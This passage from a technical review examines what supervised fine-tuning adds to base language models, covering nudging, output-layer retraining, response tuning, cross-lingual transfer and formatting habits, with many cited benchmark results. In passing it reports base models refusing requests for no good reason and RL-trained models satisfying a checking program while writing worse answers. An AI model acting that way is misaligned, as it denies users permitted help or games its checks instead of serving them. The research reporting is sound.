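The small model probably sometimes contributes knowledge as well as style, because it writes where the base model is unsure. But in one test, which asks for the last letters of several words joined together, the large Gemma model scored 6.7 percent alone and the small tuned one 4.7 percent. Together they scored 86 percent, slightly more than the large tuned model. The small model barely showed this ability by itself, so the large base model must have had it already. The way the models are combined also matters. On a smaller sample, averaging the two Llama 2 models' predictions at every token scored 48 percent, while nudging scored 58 percent.

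This is stronger evidence than the replay figures that a few words can bring out abilities from pretraining. But those words don't provide everything that later training adds. On grade-school math problems, the nudged Gemma model solved 74.6 percent and the large tuned model solved 85.4 percent. On questions about dates, they scored 49.9 and 69.6 percent, respectively.

### Retraining only the output layer

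Another way to separate style from the rest is to limit which part of the model can change. The output layer, which produces the token scores, multiplies a table of weights W by h, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the text so far:

scores = W · h

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze everything that produces h in a Llama 2 base model and trained only an adjustment to W:

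scores = (W + ΔW) · h

They did not use demonstrations for this. Instead they trained the adjustment to bring the base model's probabilities as close as possible to those of the Llama 2 chat model on the same text. The adjusted model can choose different words, but its internal processing of any given text is still the base model's. Chen and colleagues call whatever it gains "superficial knowledge". The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

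| Test | Base model | With new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, correct answers | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Toxicity score, lower is better | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score on dangerous requests, lower is better | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety and toxicity. It reproduced nearly all of the improvement in truthfulness in the smaller model, but only two-thirds of it in the 13-billion-parameter model. In mathematics, it reproduced 53 percent of the improvement in the smaller model and 62 percent in the larger one.

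A question about a bakery bill shows a changed prediction that isn't stylistic and that the output layer can't reproduce. The customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it opened with "To find the total cost", multiplied each price by the right quantity to get $204, $160 and $330, but gave the sum as $894. The chat model used the same layout and got the correct sum, $694. When Chen and colleagues replayed the chat model's answer through the base model, the base model gave 8 a higher probability than the 6 in $694.

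With the new layer, the two models' probabilities nearly matched over roughly the first ten tokens, but a gap remained after that. Lin and colleagues found that later tokens change less, but by this measure the changes that do occur there are harder to reproduce by restyling.

The method doesn't perfectly separate restyling from deeper knowledge. If the base model has already computed a fact and h contains it, a new output layer can bring that fact into the answer, even though the layer would take a long program to write down. The results also reflect SFT and RL together, because the chat model had both. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on LIMA's demonstrations alone, the proportion of true and informative answers rose from 34 to 42 percent in the smaller model and from 23 to 51 percent in the larger one, but toxicity got slightly worse in both. The safety results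 therefore can't be credited to SFT in general.

### Fewer likely answers

Comparing ranks misses changes in a token's probability that leave its rank the same. If "Chihuahua" is the most likely token in both the base model and the tuned model, it counts as unshifted, even if its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.95. But programs often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, in which case the base model would frequently name another breed and the tuned model rarely would.

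In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured this narrowing directly. They asked models to produce answers in stated proportions, such as A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and called each model 200 times. GPT-4o answered A every time. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls.

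Their measure of error is the total variation distance between the requested proportions p and the observed ones q:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The error is 0 for a perfect match and can be at most 1. For GPT-4o's answers of A, it is ½(|0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0|) = 0.3. Averaged over five such tasks, the error rose from 0.19 in the Llama-3.1-8B base model to 0.34 in its tuned version, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Base models are also unreliable. All three that Jang and colleagues tested failed both tasks with five unequal options.

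Most of these tuned models also had preference training or RL, so their results don't isolate the effect of SFT. The OLMo-2 developers released a version from each stage, so the effect of SFT can be measured separately. The error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after RL. SFT therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the increase. Mistral-7B's public description mentions SFT but not RL, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.45, so SFT can apparently cause a lot of narrowing without later stages.

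Jang and colleagues also took the difference between OLMo-2's weights before and after SFT and added it to the base model in varying amounts. The error was 0.317 when they added the full difference and 0.410 when they added 1.25 times as much. Other further training doesn't necessarily raise the error. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had ordinary pretraining on trillions more tokens, had an error of 0.168, slightly below its base model's 0.203.

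This is compatible with the "Certainly" example, where the model learned to match the proportions in its demonstrations because the prompt gave no clue to the opening. A typical SFT set has one response for each prompt, and over several passes the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that response. This may teach the model to be more certain in general, though Jang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

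GPT-4o retains the information about proportions. Its average error was 0.03 when it described the requested distribution in a single reply, compared with 0.52 when it drew samples from that distribution.

In longer answers, the format itself may cause some of the narrowing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used a version of nudging in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied single words to a 70-billion-parameter base model whenever that model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the answer, and a small number of stylistic tokens was enough to reduce the base model's range of likely continuations to about that of a tuned model. An opening such as "Sure" rules out many of the documents the prompt might have come from, including those that continue with another question. Format can't explain all of the narrowing, because Jang and colleagues also found it when the prompt asked for a single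 letter or number, which leaves little room for an opening.

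## Learning to address the question

An opening such as "Certainly" suits almost any prompt, so a model can learn it as a fixed habit. Answering what was asked is different, because a response that suits one question rarely suits another. SFT might teach a model how answers depend on questions, or the base model may have already learned this from forum threads, exam papers and interviews, and SFT may only bring it out. Researchers have tested this by removing the questions from the training data and checking whether the model still learns to answer.

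### Training on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues call this method response tuning. They took LIMA's demonstrations, replaced every prompt with an empty string, and kept the template and the responses:

L = −log p(response | empty prompt)

Response tuning teaches a model what good responses look like by training it on responses without their questions. Even so, the response-tuned Llama 2 model won 43.3 percent of comparisons with the same model after ordinary SFT, averaged over five training runs, while the base model won 2.4 percent. For the early Olmo model, response tuning raised the win rate from 4.7 to 43.7 percent.

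Some responses begin by restating the question, which could have given it away. Hewitt and colleagues found 99 of these among the 1,030 responses in their copy of the data and had GPT-4 rewrite them without the restatement. The Olmo model's win rate was then 43.3 percent, nearly the same as before. The word "assistant" in the template wasn't responsible either, since the Llama 2 model still had a win rate of 41.8 percent in the test mentioned earlier that renamed the roles A and B.

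An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with newer models and human judges. Three students rated responses to 805 instructions as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. With LIMA as the training data, the shares of unacceptable responses were:

| Model | Base model | After response tuning | After ordinary SFT |
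|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 13% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99% | 17% | 14% |

The base models' scores probably understate their abilities, because the models received the questions in a chat template they had not been trained on. When An and colleagues labelled the question "Query" and left a space after "Answer", Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave relevant but not very good responses without further training.

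Refusals are a harder test, because the model has to infer which questions call for them. An and colleagues mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into sets of 1,000 ordinary responses, again with no questions. Each refusal explained the safety rule behind it. The trained models refused harmful requests much more often than models trained without refusals. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on question-response pairs, though they needed more examples. They wrongly refused harmless requests about as often as the models trained on pairs. Evidently the models could match refusals to harmful requests without having seen them paired in training.

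The training text doesn't even have to consist of answers. An and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from news articles, had GPT-4o tidy them and adjust their tone, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the edited text. The model responded appropriately to a wide range of instructions, in a concise style like that of the excerpts.

They also removed the questions from the worked examples in URIAL, the prompt Lin and colleagues had used to steer base models. Scores stayed about the same. This is weaker evidence than the training experiments, because the prompt still explains that users write queries and the assistant answers them.

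### A change that is the same for every question

These results make sense if response tuning roughly multiplies the base model's probability for each response y by a factor f(y) that doesn't depend on the question x:

p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) · f(y) / Z(x)

Z(x) is again a rescaling term. The formula is a simplification, since gradient descent doesn't have to change a model in this way. But it shows how a model could start answering questions without learning anything new about how answers relate to questions.

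Suppose that after some question, the base model gives a total probability of 0.01 to good answers, 0.001 to answers that belong to other questions, and 0.989 to everything else, such as further questions. If the factor f is 1,000 for any text written like an answer and 1 for the rest, the three weights become 10, 1 and 0.989. After rescaling, the model gives a good answer 83 percent of the time and each of the other two about 8 percent of the time. The factor raises the weight of both kinds of answer equally, so good answers remain ten times as likely as answers to other questions, as they were in the base model.

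This only works if the base model already prefers the right answer over one written for a different question. In the response-ranking test described earlier, the Llama 2 base model did so about 80 percent of the time, and SFT did not raise that rate. Olmo's rate was 74.5 percent before SFT and 74.3 percent after. Guessing would give 50 percent. The test may understate the models' ability to match answers to questions, because the probability of a whole response shrinks with every token, so a short answer to the wrong question can score higher than a long answer to the right one.

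The three hand-written rules that Hewitt and colleagues applied to the base model's predictions are a change of nearly this kind. Each rule adds a score to the logarithm of a token's probability. "I" gets −5, which makes it about 150 times less likely relative to words the rules leave alone, and "should" gets −6. The base model tended to use such words to refuse requests for no good reason. The exclamation mark and the symbols for headings and lists get +1, which makes them 2.7 times more likely. Any token already used gets −1.5. In the published code, this penalty also covers the words of the user's prompt, so it discourages the model from repeating the question and partly depends on what the user asked.

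The base model with these rules won only about a quarter of comparisons with the SFT model. Its responses can read like answers and stay on topic without addressing the question. When a user asked how kickball is played, the model gave a good explanation that compared the game to baseball. But when asked how US states got their names, it wrote that the United States is a country in North America, gave its population, and moved on to the first European settlers.

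A more recent paper, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), tested whether OLMo 2 models could keep track of things in a story. On open-ended questions, tuned models scored up to 52.4 percentage points higher than their base models. Tuning did not improve scores on an implicit test of the same ability, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5 to 78.0 percent. The base models could evidently follow the story but often failed to show it when questioned.

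### Training on a single narrow task

If SFT mainly raises the probability of good responses, training on responses that would be bad for most questions shouldn't help. Hewitt and colleagues tried this with five datasets, each covering a single task. These contained 374 requests for short Python programs, 1,000 mathematical word problems with worked solutions, 571 poems with their titles, 1,000 recipes, and 1,000 chess games. The prompt for each chess game was just the two players' ratings. They then compared each model's answers to general questions with those of the same base model after SFT on LIMA:

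| Training data | Win rate, Llama 2 | Win rate, Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained on four of the five tasks answer questions in general, though they keep some traces of their training task. The recipe model began its answer about the names of US states with a hyphen, as every recipe in its training data did. The word-problem model often ended ordinary answers with four hash signs and a number, the format for final results in its training data. It used the full layout of a worked solution mainly for prompts that resembled word problems.

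The chess model was the exception and responded to almost everything with a game of chess. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games start in so few ways. That fits the account of training given earlier, in which corrections add up when many demonstrations share them. Many games begin "1. e4", so training pushes the model towards that opening after any prompt, and text that starts this way almost has to continue as chess. The hyphen at the start of a recipe probably carries over to other prompts in the same way, but an answer about US states can start with a hyphen too. The chess data also has no ordinary language in its prompts or responses, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

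The single-task results are harder to explain than response tuning. The poem model's fine-tuning data contained no response that would suit a question about history, so fine-tuning can't have taught it what such responses look like. It may have learned something more general, such as that the text after the assistant's marker should follow the preceding instruction. Or, as the hand-written rules suggest, the gap between continuing a document and answering a question may be small enough that many different changes to the model happen to close part of it. Hewitt and colleagues favour the second explanation but did not examine what changed inside the trained models. All of these results would also be less surprising if base training included instruction data.

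### What the questions add

Response tuning still performs worse than ordinary SFT. An and colleagues compared the two on a benchmark that splits each instruction into separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 77 percent of them after SFT on question-and-answer pairs and 69 percent after response tuning. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 79 and 74 percent. One instruction asked for five questions about thermodynamics for a physics exam, each followed by at least two keywords in brackets, separated by a semicolon. The model trained on pairs did this. The response-tuned model also wrote suitable questions but missed some of the details, putting the keywords before the questions and separating them with commas.

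Some evidence from inside the models also suggests that training on pairs changes how they process a request. *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (2024) reports that SFT leads attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, to pick up more relationships involving the verbs of an instruction. This change goes beyond a uniform preference for answers, but the finding doesn't show how much the answers improve.

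Kung and Peng (2023) reached a more sceptical conclusion a year earlier in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*. They fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on hundreds of academic language tasks. Each prompt normally contained a definition of the task, two worked examples and the item to be answered. In a simplified version, they reduced the definition to a list of permitted labels for classification tasks and deleted it for most others. Models trained and tested on the simplified prompts did almost as well as those given the full definitions.

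Another version kept the definition but gave a worked example with the wrong answer in the right form. With up to 50 training items per task, the wrong answer made almost no difference, and with 200, correct examples worked only slightly better.

Much of the improvement on classification came from learning which answers were permitted. After training on one item per task, the share of responses that were valid labels rose from 27 to 97 percent, and the share of correct answers rose from about 13 to 43 percent. Picking a permitted label at random would have been correct 42.6 percent of the time. With 200 items per task, the model answered 52 percent correctly, so it had learned more than which labels were permitted.

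These results don't show that fine-tuned models ignore instructions. A model without a definition could often infer the task from the two worked examples. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on a much wider range of requests. Its score on tasks that require written answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they simplified the definitions, so it had been using them. They add that the base model may already understand instructions to some degree, but they did not study this. If it does, training with stripped instructions could work for the same reason as response tuning.

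Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged the instructions instead of removing them. Using about 123,000 demonstrations, they deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words, usually about a quarter of the words in an instruction. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained entirely on damaged instructions scored 66.0 percent on a test of general knowledge, against 65.8 for one trained on the originals. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model trained on damaged instructions scored 66.2 and the other scored 63.0.

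These two tests are weak evidence about whether the instructions matter, because the untuned model had already scored 65.8 and 64.5 percent on them and fine-tuning of either kind made little difference. Most of the damaged instructions would also still make sense to a reader.

### Following a conversation

In a conversation, the model has to relate its answer to everything said so far as well as to the latest message. LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations each had one prompt and one response. Zhou and colleagues tested the model in ten live conversations and found it surprisingly coherent. It referred back to earlier turns, but in six of the ten conversations it had failed to do what was asked by the third exchange. In total, 15 of its 42 responses were failures.

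They then added 30 conversations to the training data, writing 10 themselves and adapting 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange. After they retrained the model from the base model on all 1,030 examples, it failed in 1 of 46 turns. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent. When they compared whole conversations, they judged the new model significantly better in seven and tied with the old one in three.

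In one conversation, the user asks where a scientist with a new time machine would go, then asks for the answer as a fictional essay. The original LIMA repeated much of its first answer almost word for word. The retrained model wrote a story in which the traveller visits ancient Egypt and dines with an adviser to the pharaoh. It still made mistakes, such as giving the story a title about ancient astronauts, who don't appear in it.

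Zhou and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the model had learned to converse in pretraining. Thirty examples seem too few to teach the skill from scratch, and the original model could already converse to some extent. But the improvement was measured on only ten conversations, so its size is uncertain.

### From one language to others

If SFT taught a separate link between each kind of question and its answer, training in English would help little in Russian. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) translated 4,640 English demonstrations into 11 other languages and fine-tuned a separate copy of Google's PaLM 2 on each of the 12 languages. They then compared every copy, in each language, with the copy trained in that language, so a score of 50 percent means that training in another language worked just as well.

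All the copies learned to answer in the other languages to some extent. Training in English gave the best average. The copy trained in Hindi had the lowest, but it still scored above 30 percent in nine of the other 11 languages. The models also consistently replied in the language of the question. When Shaham and colleagues replaced just 40 of the English demonstrations with examples spread over the other languages, scores in those languages rose considerably. In a similar experiment with six training languages, a small share of multilingual examples also improved answers in languages missing from the fine-tuning data.

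PaLM 2 had learned from text in hundreds of languages, which presumably made this easier. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, used Llama 2, whose pretraining data was mostly English. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version on 15,000 English demonstrations and had speakers of each language rate its answers from 0 to 2. Helpfulness averaged 1.77 in English and 1.35 across French, Portuguese and Russian, while factual accuracy averaged 1.80 in English and 1.46 across the other three. The practice of answering transferred better than factual knowledge did. The model replied in the right language nearly every time, but when asked in another language about a sport popular in the United States, it sometimes invented the rules, even though it could explain the sport well in English.

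The amount of training data mattered more in other languages than in English. When Chirkova and Nikoulina used LIMA's 1,000 English demonstrations instead, helpfulness was still 1.60 in English but only 0.94 in the other languages, where the model often replied in the wrong language or wrote incoherent text. They attribute this to overfitting to English. Setting the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, too high had a similar effect. A small dataset can therefore be enough to teach a model to answer in the language of the demonstrations but not in others.

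Other experiments also found transfer between languages. *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning* (2024), by LG AI Research, found that training in Korean improved performance on English tasks and vice versa, often by about as much as training in the same language. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025), all the fine-tuning data was in English, yet models that gained more on an English knowledge test also tended to gain more on its Chinese and Japanese versions. However, *English is Not All You Need* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that English isn't always the best language to start from.

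### When the instruction conflicts with a familiar task

In most of these tests, the natural response to a question is also the one the user wants. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, separated the two by giving models familiar tasks with unusual instructions. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. The failure rate counts only questions that the model got right under the ordinary instruction:

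failure rate = P(usual answer under the unusual instruction | correct under the ordinary one)

They tested five tuned models from the Qwen3.5 family on nine datasets. The results for three of these were:

| Model size (parameters) | Choose a wrong option (RACE-Middle) | Report the opposite sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | Double the answer (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
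| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest model read a passage, found the correct option, and chose it even when the instruction said to answer incorrectly. Picking one of the four options at random would have given a failure rate of only 25 percent. Larger models mostly followed the instruction, with exceptions such as the 27-billion-parameter model's results on doubling. At intermediate sizes, the failure rate also depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. On financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57 percent over three versions of the instruction, with a standard deviation of 47 points.

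Some of these failures may reflect the difficulty of the task more than disregard for the instruction. To give the opposite sentiment, a model has to work out the true one and then reverse it, and the test allowed no written reasoning. The smallest model's figure for doubling is also unreliable, because that model solved fewer than a tenth of the 180 problems in the first place.

The high failure rates still suggest a limit to the idea that SFT only uncovers a link the base model already has. In ordinary text, a multiple-choice question is likely to be followed by the correct option. If SFT only made answers more probable in general, the correct option would stay ahead of the wrong ones, unless the base model already gave enough weight to the word "incorrectly". The larger Qwen models may have learned to give it that weight during pretraining or during later training on pairs of requests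 and responses. Farajidizaji and Raina tested only finished models, so their results don't show which.

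## Learning structure: openings, lists and sections

Much of an answer's organisation follows from its first few words, because the model predicts each token from everything it has already written. After "Here are some tips:", a list is very likely, and after a first numbered item, a second is too. SFT can therefore change the layout of a whole answer by changing a few predictions near its start.

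### From an opening to a list

The chance that an answer becomes a list depends on how the answer opens:

p(list) = Σₒ p(o) · p(list | o)

Here o stands for each possible opening. Suppose a base model opens 2 percent of its answers with "Here are", and 95 percent of those answers turn into lists, compared with 10 percent of other answers. About 12 percent of all answers are then lists. If SFT raises the opening's probability to 60 percent and changes nothing else, the share of lists rises to 61 percent. These numbers are invented, but Lin and colleagues found that "Here" and "1" are among the words that shift most often.

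Zhou and colleagues print one LIMA answer that follows the whole sequence. A parent asks how to help a clever six-year-old, who finds the other children at school boring, make friends. The answer begins with an acknowledgement that it's great she is so smart and that being ahead of other children can be tough. It then introduces five bullet points with "Here are a few ideas" and a colon. Each bullet opens with a short instruction and then explains it. The first is to talk with her about friendship, and the others cover her interests, play dates, social skills and practice. The closing paragraph gives the most important advice, which is to let her know that it's okay to be different.

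A demonstration in the training data, answering a researcher who is nervous about attending a first academic conference, has the same structure. The response sympathises, introduces "some tips", gives five bullets that mostly open with an instruction, and ends with the reassurance that everyone else is probably shy too. The advice would not help a six-year-old, but the order of the parts still applies.

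Models can learn section headings in the same way. *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) describes fine-tuning on engineering answers divided into Solution, Method and Teaching Points. Before fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter model never used the Solution heading and used Method in 13 percent of answers. Fine-tuning raised both rates substantially. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of answers with Teaching Points from 56 percent to between 87 and 96 percent, depending on how many weights the training could change.

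### Taking the opening or the list away

If tuned models rely on these patterns, forbidding them should make the answers worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a restriction to each of 40 requests for explanations, advice or analysis. When Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was told to leave out the conversational opener, its answers shrank from 448 to 113 words on average, and GPT-4o rated them 40 percent less comprehensive. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the drop in comprehensiveness was 18 percent. Some of this may be reasonable, since a user who asks a model to skip the preamble often wants a short answer.

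A ban on bullets, numbered lists and dashes is less open to that reading. GPT-4o compared answers with and without the ban, for both base models and their tuned versions. The change in comprehensiveness was:

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12% | −17% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +16% | −18% |
| Mistral-7B | −6% | −3% |

In two of the three families, the tuned model depends on lists in a way the base model doesn't. These models also had later training, so SFT may not be the only cause. In a smaller comparison across eight prompts, the tuned models' answers without lists were 89 percent as long as their unrestricted answers but contained only 58 percent of the same factual claims. The second figure probably overstates the loss, because a second unrestricted answer would also leave out some of the original claims.

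The models can usually express the missing material in another form. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues banned either commas or the word "the", Llama's answers fell to 49 percent of their usual length. When Llama wrote freely first and then rewrote the answer to obey the ban, its answers kept 96 percent of their usual length. For Qwen, the figures were 13 and 59 percent.

It is less clear that the opening words cause what follows. Restricted and unrestricted answers diverge within the first one to three tokens, which is consistent with the structure being set early. But the researchers could predict an answer's length from the model's internal state before it had written anything, and they conclude that the model plans its answer while reading the prompt. This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because two-thirds of the test prompts contained a ban and answers to those prompts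 were much shorter, so a predictor could do well just by detecting the ban. The opener may cause the list, or both may result from a choice the model made before writing.

### Six demonstrations with requested sections

A model that has learned to use lists may still fail to follow a layout the user specifies. An early version of LIMA answered many questions well but was unreliable when the user asked for bullet points or a document with particular parts. Zhou and colleagues added six demonstrations with formatting requirements. One was a product page with sections called Highlights, About the Product and How to Use, and another turned an article into questions and answers.

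They then asked for a coffee shop marketing plan with five named parts, from goals to a timeline and budget. Without the six demonstrations, the model wrote an executive summary for an invented "Java Jolt Coffee Bar" in Pittsburgh. The summary described what the plan would include, but the model never wrote the plan. With the demonstrations, it wrote all five sections under the requested headings, even though the training data contained no marketing plans. The sections included details such as a dollar off drinks on weekday afternoons and $50 a month for email software.

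The other example was a request to summarise a news report in bullet points. The earlier model had continued the report, including a quotation attributed to Nancy Pelosi, much as a base model might. The retrained model listed the main points.

Zhou and colleagues show only these two pairs of outputs as evidence. They say responses to a few test questions improved greatly, but they give no count or score. Of the two prompts shown, only the marketing plan was unlike the training examples. A separate check of the finished model gives somewhat broader support. On 20 prompts with no training example of a similar format, they judged 45 percent of responses excellent and 20 percent failures. In a random sample of 50 prompts, most of which had a related training example, they judged 50 percent excellent and 12 percent failures.

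The team also deliberately wrote its 200 training responses in a uniform style, and many of them acknowledge the question before answering it. Preliminary experiments suggested that this consistency generally helped, though the team reports no numbers. It guesses that the opening helps the model form a chain of thought, as the prompt "let's think step by step" can. A simpler explanation is that a shared opening is easy to learn and makes an answer the likely continuation.

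Lin and colleagues used a similar layout without any training. The worked examples in their prompt, URIAL, affirm the request, give background, list items in detail and close with a summary. They chose this style after noticing that people often disliked answers modelled on plainer examples, even when the facts were right.

### Rewriting the training answers

Researchers can measure how much layout matters by changing it in the training data while trying to keep the content the same. In *Reformatted Alignment*, Fan and colleagues (2024) wrote a preferred format for each of 46 kinds of task. The email format, for example, included a subject line, a greeting and an introduction. A classifier identified the task, and ChatGPT rewrote the existing response to fit the format, unless the request called for something else. For questions that depend on facts, ChatGPT also received Google search results.

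Across three general datasets, the rewriting changed between 16 and 30 percent of the responses. Llama-2-13B models trained on the rewritten data had AlpacaEval win rates 2.5 to 3.9 points higher than models trained on the originals, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. But the change in layout may not have caused the improvement. For one of the datasets, Open-Platypus, the researchers repeated the rewriting without search results. The combined score on general benchmarks, roughly on a ten-point scale, was then 6.18, the same as with the original data. With search results, it was 6.24.

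The effect on mathematics was much larger. Fan and colleagues rewrote all the worked solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and compared them with solutions to which ChatGPT had only added explanations:

| Training solutions | Average length in tokens | Llama-2-13B, correct | Mistral-7B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | 46.8% | 61.3% |
| With added explanations | 342 | 48.6% | 53.4% |
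| Reformatted | 328 | 56.6% | 68.2% |

Length alone can't explain the gain, because the solutions with added explanations were slightly longer than the reformatted ones and helped much less. But the reformatted solutions were two and a half times as long as the originals, so ChatGPT had clearly added material as well as rearranging it. The Mistral results also vary between experiments. Elsewhere in the paper, the same comparison gives 57.6 percent for the original solutions and 62.5 percent for the reformatted ones.

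Another comparison comes closer to testing layout alone. The researchers had ChatGPT produce two variants of the new format, one with calculations separated from the text and one with special marks around equations. Llama's accuracy hardly changed, at 55.6 and 57.0 percent, but Mistral's fell to 62.1 and 63.6 percent. The layout of a solution can evidently matter for at least some models, though separate rewrites may also differ in content.

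In Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations, replacing 5 percent of the responses with reformatted ones improved general scores about two-thirds as much as replacing 30 percent did. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that learning style and format takes little data. However, the two-thirds estimate is rough because the whole improvement was only 0.27 points on the combined scale.

### Default layouts and requested ones

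A model has a default layout, which it uses when nobody specifies one, and producing a different layout on request is a separate ability. Later training can strengthen or weaken this default. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared ten essays by the Llama 3.1 8B base model with ten by its tuned version. The base model's essays contained 28 pieces of markdown, the simple markup for headings, lists and bold text, and the tuned model's contained 5. The comparison is small, but it shows that a base model can use markdown without being asked and that tuning doesn't always increase its use.

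IFEval has been the standard test of whether models follow requested layouts. It uses 25 types of requirement that a short program can check. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that developers have trained their models too closely on those 25. Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question. In 2025, even small models often scored above 80 percent on IFEval, while leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50 percent on IFBench.

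They also tested each stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters. The last row shows the preference-trained version after extra RL that rewarded it for meeting such requirements:

| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Finished model | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
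| With RL on requirements | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

After SFT, the model had already reached most of its final IFEval score, but its IFBench score was still low. The IFBench score rose considerably only with the extra RL, whose training requirements included IFEval's but none of IFBench's. The model also handled familiar layouts much better than new ones. Before the extra RL, the preference-trained model met 94 percent of the layout requirements in IFEval and 35 percent of the formatting requirements in IFBench.

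A model can meet a requirement without giving a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. A model trained with the extra RL tends to obey the rule but write a worse recipe, while many other models write the recipe and break the rule. When the team applied this RL directly to a Qwen2.5 base model, the model learned to satisfy the checking program but not to write answers people would want, scoring 53.7 on IFBench but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval.

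Scores have risen since then, but unevenly. LLM Stats, which collects published results, listed Qwen3.5-27B at 95 percent on IFEval in June 2026. Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard in November with 83.3 percent. But the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) reported that three leading Claude models scored between 54 and 59 percent on IFBench in May, even though one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis' ranking for general ability. Ai2 suggests that developers put more effort into training for coding and tool use, and that this rarely improves how well models follow detailed instructions.

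*ReFormBench* (2026) tests how reliably models can correct the layout of an answer they have already given. It covers features a user wants and features a user forbids, including titles, bullets and introductions.

### Lists where they don't belong

A default layout is unhelpful when a model applies it to every request. Fan and colleagues did not reformat stories and poems because no standard format suits them. When they rewrote Open-Platypus without first checking what each request called for, the combined general score fell from 6.24 to 6.17, and average accuracy on knowledge tests fell from 41.4 to 39.8 percent. They suggest the models had become worse at doing what the user asked.

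Judges may not penalise this, because many of them like lists and markup for their own sake. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed a single feature from responses and asked judges to choose between the original and edited versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with a list 76 percent of the time and the version with bold text 90 percent of the time.

Evidence about human judges is less direct. In a large collection of votes by chatbot users, the winning responses had more lists and bold text than the losing ones, but they were also longer and differed in content. Human judges in Fan and colleagues' study rated original and reformatted answers as equally readable more often than GPT-4 did. Some of the gains that better-organised answers show under model judges are therefore probably due to a bias towards the formatting itself.

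Preference training and RL can teach a model to use the formatting that judges prefer. Both often rely on a reward model, which predicts a judge's preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained one on about 71,600 pairs of responses with no lists or bold text, and it scored responses with lists higher 51 percent of the time, close to chance. Adding some 500 pairs in which the response with a list always won raised this to 77.5 percent. A similar number of pairs favouring bold text raised the rate for bold text from 57.5 to 88 percent.

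They then used four reward models, some with these added biases and one without, in preference training for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model already used lists and bold text often, and training with each of the four made it use them more. So a model that overuses lists may have learned the habit from its demonstrations, but later training can make it much stronger.

### Templates and variety

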